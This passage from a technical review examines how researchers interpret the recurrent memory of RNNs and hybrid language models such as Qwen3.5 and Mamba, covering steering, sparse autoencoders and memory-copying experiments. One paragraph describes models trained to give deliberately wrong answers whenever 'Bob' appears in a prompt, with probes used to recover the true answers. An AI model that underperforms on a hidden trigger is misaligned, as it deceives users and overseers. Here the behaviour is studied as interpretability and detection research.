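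To find where a switch begins, Torre and colleagues measured the average number of steps from each point on the loop until the most likely symbol changed. The average was more than eight in the slow regions, fewer than two in the fast passages, and two to eight in the "kick zones" between them. They then started 30 runs from the same point with different noise. Runs from a slow region spread out, and only some of them left it. Runs that had already entered a fast passage stayed close together. Noise therefore determines when the network leaves a region but has little influence on the route.

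In the network trained on the two-state chain, six of the 150 units start the switches, three for each direction. Torre and colleagues call them kick neurons. In a slow region, the total input to these units is well below zero, so ReLU keeps them off. In a kick zone, the input is close to zero, and a little noise can turn them on. The three units for one direction then excite one another and suppress the other three. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, add up noise over many steps and push the kick neurons' input towards zero.

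Torre and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network and rerunning it for 60 steps from the same starting points with the same noise.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The network stays in its slow region |
| Remove the noise that reaches them through the larger groups | The network stays in its slow region |
| Double either of these | The network switches but overshoots the other region |
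| Make similar changes to units outside the larger groups | The network switches as before |

These tests are much stronger evidence than a decoded belief, because strengthening the proposed cause had a different effect from removing it, and changing other units left the switching intact. The published results are sample paths and counts of the eigenvalues that sustain the loop, so they do not show how much each change alters the switching rate over many runs. Torre and colleagues found similar wiring in networks trained on the longer chains and the fully connected HMM. But all six HMMs were fairly symmetrical, and a network trained on a less regular one might work differently.

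A five-state HMM fitted to the output of the network trained on a five-state chain could describe that output well, even though the network has no separate slow region for each state. The HMM would not capture how the network switches, because it gives the same chance of leaving a state at every step, whereas the network's chance of switching depends on the noise it has accumulated. It also could not predict that silencing three units would stop the network from switching in one direction.

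## Reading the memory of recent recurrent language models

Torre and colleagues' networks had at most 200 hidden units. Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of the smallest recent language models with recurrent layers, keeps about 4.7 million numbers in its recurrent memory, in 288 matrices of 128 by 128 spread over 18 layers. Nobody could colour a text by each of these numbers in turn, so researchers have looked for other ways to read the memory.

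### How recurrence returned

An attention layer in a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word) it has read. To look something up, it compares a query vector with all the stored keys. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text, while a recurrent layer's memory has a fixed size.

Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, explain that Mamba and RWKV restrict the recurrence so that training can process all the tokens of a text in parallel. Many such designs, including state-space models like Mamba and the family known as linear attention, fit a general form given in *M²RNN* (2026):

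$$H_t = H_{t-1} A(x_t) + B(x_t)$$

The memory $H_t$ is a matrix, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the current input but not on the memory. No tanh acts on the result. This makes training faster but limits what the network can compute, especially in tasks that require tracking a changing state.

The main recent models are hybrids of recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). NVIDIA's models use mostly Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two smaller ones. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka (2026) counts 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

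The Qwen developers kept some attention layers because individual earlier tokens are difficult to reproduce exactly from a memory of fixed size. In their tests with 25-billion-parameter models, a hybrid outperformed an all-attention model on eight of nine benchmarks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), however, describes a model for code editors whose developers tried similar hybrids but chose attention because the hybrids were slower on short inputs. They expect better software to narrow that gap.

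### How Gated DeltaNet updates its memory

The recurrent layers in the Qwen models are a version of Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*. Each layer has several heads, which work independently, and each head has its own memory matrix $S$. For every token, the head computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a query $q_t$ and two gates between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. It then updates and reads the memory:

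$$\tilde S_{t-1} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - \tilde S_{t-1}^\top k_t$$

$$S_t = \tilde S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

- **Decay.** The gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the memory by the same factor.
- **Error.** The head looks up what the memory already holds under the new key and subtracts it from the new value.
- **Write.** It adds a share $\beta_t$ of this error to the memory, under the same key.
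- **Read.** The query retrieves the values stored under keys that resemble it.

For example, suppose the memory holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0). A new token has the same key and the value (5, 1), with $\alpha_t = 0.9$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$. Decay reduces the stored value to (2.7, 0.9), so the error is (2.3, 0.1). Adding half of the error gives (3.85, 0.95), which is halfway between the decayed value and the new one. The simplest form of linear attention would add the two original values and return (8, 2). Mamba-2 applies the decay but doesn't subtract the decayed value from the new one, so it would return (7.7, 1.9).

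Values stored under different keys interfere with each other unless the keys are at right angles. A head with 128-number keys can have at most 128 such keys. Yang and colleagues tested this limit by hiding a number in a long text. At about 4,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters found the number 92.2% of the time, and a similar Mamba-2 model found it 56.2% of the time. At about 8,000 tokens, the figures fell to 29.6% and 17.0%.

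Later designs give the head finer control. Kimi Delta Attention, from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has a separate decay rate for each coordinate of the key, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls erasing and writing separately, whereas $\beta_t$ controls both in the original.

This kind of memory is in one way easier to analyse than an LSTM's, because the update is exactly linear in the old memory once the gates and keys are known. A researcher can therefore follow one write's effect through later steps without the approximations that Sussillo and Barak needed. However, each write is spread over the whole matrix and overlaps with many others, which makes analysis harder.

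### Tools made for transformers

Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability techniques do not apply directly to these models. Paulo and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2024, after trying three techniques on versions of Mamba and RWKV without attention layers. All three can work on the residual stream, which transformers also have. It is the vector that each layer reads and adds to at a given token.

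They first tried steering vectors, which they computed as the average difference in the residual stream between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. In both models, it had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as flattery.

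The second technique, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream. As in transformers, the predictions improved from layer to layer.

For the third, they trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". Six kinds of probe recovered the right answers with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba and 0.52 to 0.75 in the transformer.

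These results show that the residual streams of the two kinds of model are similar enough for the same tools to work on both, but they reveal little about the recurrent memory. Paulo and colleagues studied the memory directly only when they computed steering vectors from it. They took the memory after an instruction to write in French, subtracted the memory after an instruction to write in English, and added half the difference to an RWKV model's memory just before it began a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. An ordinary steering vector has to be added at every token, but the memory carried this change forward. Steering both the memory and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering one of them. They did not try to trace circuits.

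### Comparing features in Mamba and Pythia

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one feature, even when single units respond to several. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used these dictionaries to compare Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a small transformer, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*.

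They ran Mamba and Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each entry was active. They then matched each Mamba entry to the Pythia entry with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. They called a pair aligned if its similarity was above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's entries had an aligned match. They concluded that the two designs learn almost the same features.

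The evidence for this is weak. The highest similarity between any two entries was only 0.41. If two entries with that similarity are active equally often, each is active on about 58% of the tokens where the other is active. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores and did not measure how similar unrelated entries would be. Two unrelated entries that are each active on half of all tokens would have a similarity of 0.33 by chance.

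The models were also small, and they differed in depth and dictionary size. Mamba-130m has 24 layers and its dictionary had 12,288 entries, while Pythia-70m has six layers and its dictionary had 32,768. The larger Pythia dictionary gave each Mamba entry more possible matches. Nagaraj and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Wang and others that used a different measure and found broad similarity between Mamba and Pythia.

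Only three Mamba entries fell below the threshold. One was active on table timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its closest match in Pythia was active only on the timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated details, but they accept that the smaller dictionary could have the same effect. They also applied their autoencoders to the residual stream, so they did not examine the recurrent memory itself.

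### What Mamba forgets

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild whole texts from the memory to find out what it retains. Their autoencoders, which do not use a sparse dictionary, pair two copies of a Mamba model. The first has fixed weights and reads a text. The second starts from the resulting memory and learns to reproduce the text. Anything it reproduces must have been in the memory, apart from what it can guess.

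A separate decoder was trained for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens and scored out of 100 on the overlap between the original and rebuilt text. Mamba-130m scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long texts.

The losses were uneven. The table shows how often words of certain kinds were missing from rebuilt news text of 256 tokens.

| Kind of word | Mamba-130m | Mamba-1.4B |
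|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Names of organisations | 35.8% | 12.3% |

At the same length, Mamba-130m scored 41.6 on mathematical text and 69.7 on web pages. It scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on matching tweets in Standard American English. Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data explains part of the pattern. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", occurred about 16,000 times.

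However, when a word is missing from the decoder's output, Mamba may still remember it and the decoder may have failed to read it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their tests suggests it matters. When the text was a single token repeated many times, the decoder usually produced the right token but kept repeating it until it reached the length limit. The decoder scored only 0.5 on sequences of random numbers, but it had learned from ordinary text, where such sequences are rare. The scores are therefore a lower bound on how much can be recovered, and we cannot tell from them which of the recovered words Mamba uses in its own predictions.

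The paper contradicts itself on how a token's position affects recall. The text says that Mamba forgets early tokens more often than recent ones, but the caption of the accompanying figure says that later positions have more errors.

### What the memory does in a hybrid

Researchers can change a hybrid model's recurrent memory and leave its key-value cache alone, or the reverse. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. After the model read a context, they reset one of its two memories and then gave it a question.

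With only the key-value cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items from a list or a small dictionary, but with only the recurrent memory they found none. The pattern reversed for instructions to answer in a certain language, where the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent memory and about 1% with only the cache. A model told to answer only in French could still name French as the requested language when it had only the cache, but it replied in English.

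Resetting one memory puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, which could itself cause failures. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent memory from another, both produced by normal reading. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested by the second.

The recurrent memory also kept a rough impression of what the model had read. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only this memory often wrongly identified "sleep" as one of the words in the list. It made a similar mistake with "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely when only one half of the word had appeared.

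In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that the recurrent memory also helps with exact lookup. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. Just before the last token, they copied the recurrent memory of three neighbouring layers from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the first prompt. Copying the memory of earlier groups of layers had no effect.

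These three layers come just before an attention layer that looks up the answer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the recurrent memory stores which word the question is about and that the attention layer uses this to form its query. This is compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' result, because the models in their tests always read the question normally after the reset.

The same layers would have looked unimportant in an ablation. When Zeng and colleagues removed the layers' recurrent output, the next attention layer's focus on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later layers compensated. Copying a state can therefore reveal a role that removing it hides. Similarly, in Radford and colleagues' network, redundant sentiment information hid the effect of removing one unit. In a model with 27 billion parameters, copying the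 output of any single group of layers could not redirect the answer, but copying the output of five groups together redirected it 98% of the time.

The computation also worked in a different kind of model. Zeng and colleagues replaced two groups of Mamba-2 layers in Granite 4.0-7B with Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen, using linear maps to translate between the models. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero without the layers and 18% with the recurrent part of the inserted layers switched off. The reverse replacement reached only 46%, compared with 35% when the layers were simply removed. All these results come from short, artificial lookup tasks, so it is unclear how much of what the memory does they cover.

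### Replacing one write in the memory

Copying a whole memory shows what it does, but not what its parts are. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) looked for the parts by training sparse autoencoders on the memory matrices. Gated DeltaNet only writes products of a key and a value, so Young gave every dictionary entry the same form, $a b^\top$, with $a$ in place of the key and $b$ in place of the value. Each entry then needs only 256 numbers, instead of the 16,384 in an ordinary entry.

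For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the method has five steps:

1. Run the model on 5,000 passages of web text and record the memory matrix of one head.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each matrix from a few of its 2,048 entries.
3. At a token where some entries are active, remove the model's real write and insert the most active entry, scaled by its activation.
4. Let the model continue, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from the original ones.
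5. Repeat the test with the write deleted, and again with a random entry in its place.

Young tested 4,851 positions, using one head in each of three layers. At 92.4% of them, the learned entry kept the output closer to the original than deleting the write did. In the middle of the three layers, the median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.40 with the learned entry, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random entry. A separate test of individual entries gave medians below 0.001, so the order of the three conditions is more informative than the sizes of the divergences.

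Beating deletion is a weak test, since an entry can do so while losing much of what the model wrote. The entries also did not need their special form. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same head and afterwards reduced its entries to the nearest key-times-value pattern. These entries beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for those with the special form.

Some entries had a recognisable trigger. One was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another on pieces of newly introduced names. Like the labels for Karpathy and colleagues' coloured cells, these descriptions come from passages where the entry was active.

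### Predicting the effect of a write

Because the memory update is linear, Young could also derive a formula for how an added entry changes the score of a possible next word at a later token $t$:

$$\Delta \approx G\,(a \cdot q_t)\,(b \cdot u)$$

Here $G$ is the product of the decay gates since the write, $a \cdot q_t$ measures how well the later query matches the entry's key part, and $u$ is the direction in the head's values that raises the word's score. If the gate stays at 0.98 for 20 tokens, $G$ is about 0.67. With a match of 0.5 and a value term of 0.6, the word's score rises by about 0.2. The formula leaves out erasure by later writes, so it is most accurate when later keys are nearly at right angles to $a$.

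The formula predicted the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98, but across only eight entries. Young also used it to design 2,000 new writes that should raise the score of a chosen word. The score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was only 0.16.

Stronger edits could change what the model wrote. For words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, Young wrote the chosen direction into the memory at three tokens in a row, at three times the size of a normal write. The words then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third before. Over all 1,200 trials, which included three other groups of words, the share was 25%, so the words in those groups never appeared.

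### Where the replacement failed

The replacement test also worked on Mamba-2-370M, where learned entries beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. Young changed the form of the entries to match Mamba-2's writes. The formula did not carry over to Mamba-2, and edits based on it had no effect on the text the model produced. On RWKV-7, the learned entries beat deletion only 45.3% of the time.

The method also failed on a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the head Young tested, the entries beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is about chance. The autoencoder had rebuilt this model's memory more accurately than the smaller model's, so accurate rebuilding does not guarantee entries that can replace real writes. Young suggests training the autoencoder to match the writes directly.

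The entries also depend on the training run. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, the number of entries of each type stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of individual entries had a close match in another run. A labelled entry therefore belongs to one of many possible dictionaries for the same memory, and another researcher who trained a new dictionary would probably not find it there.
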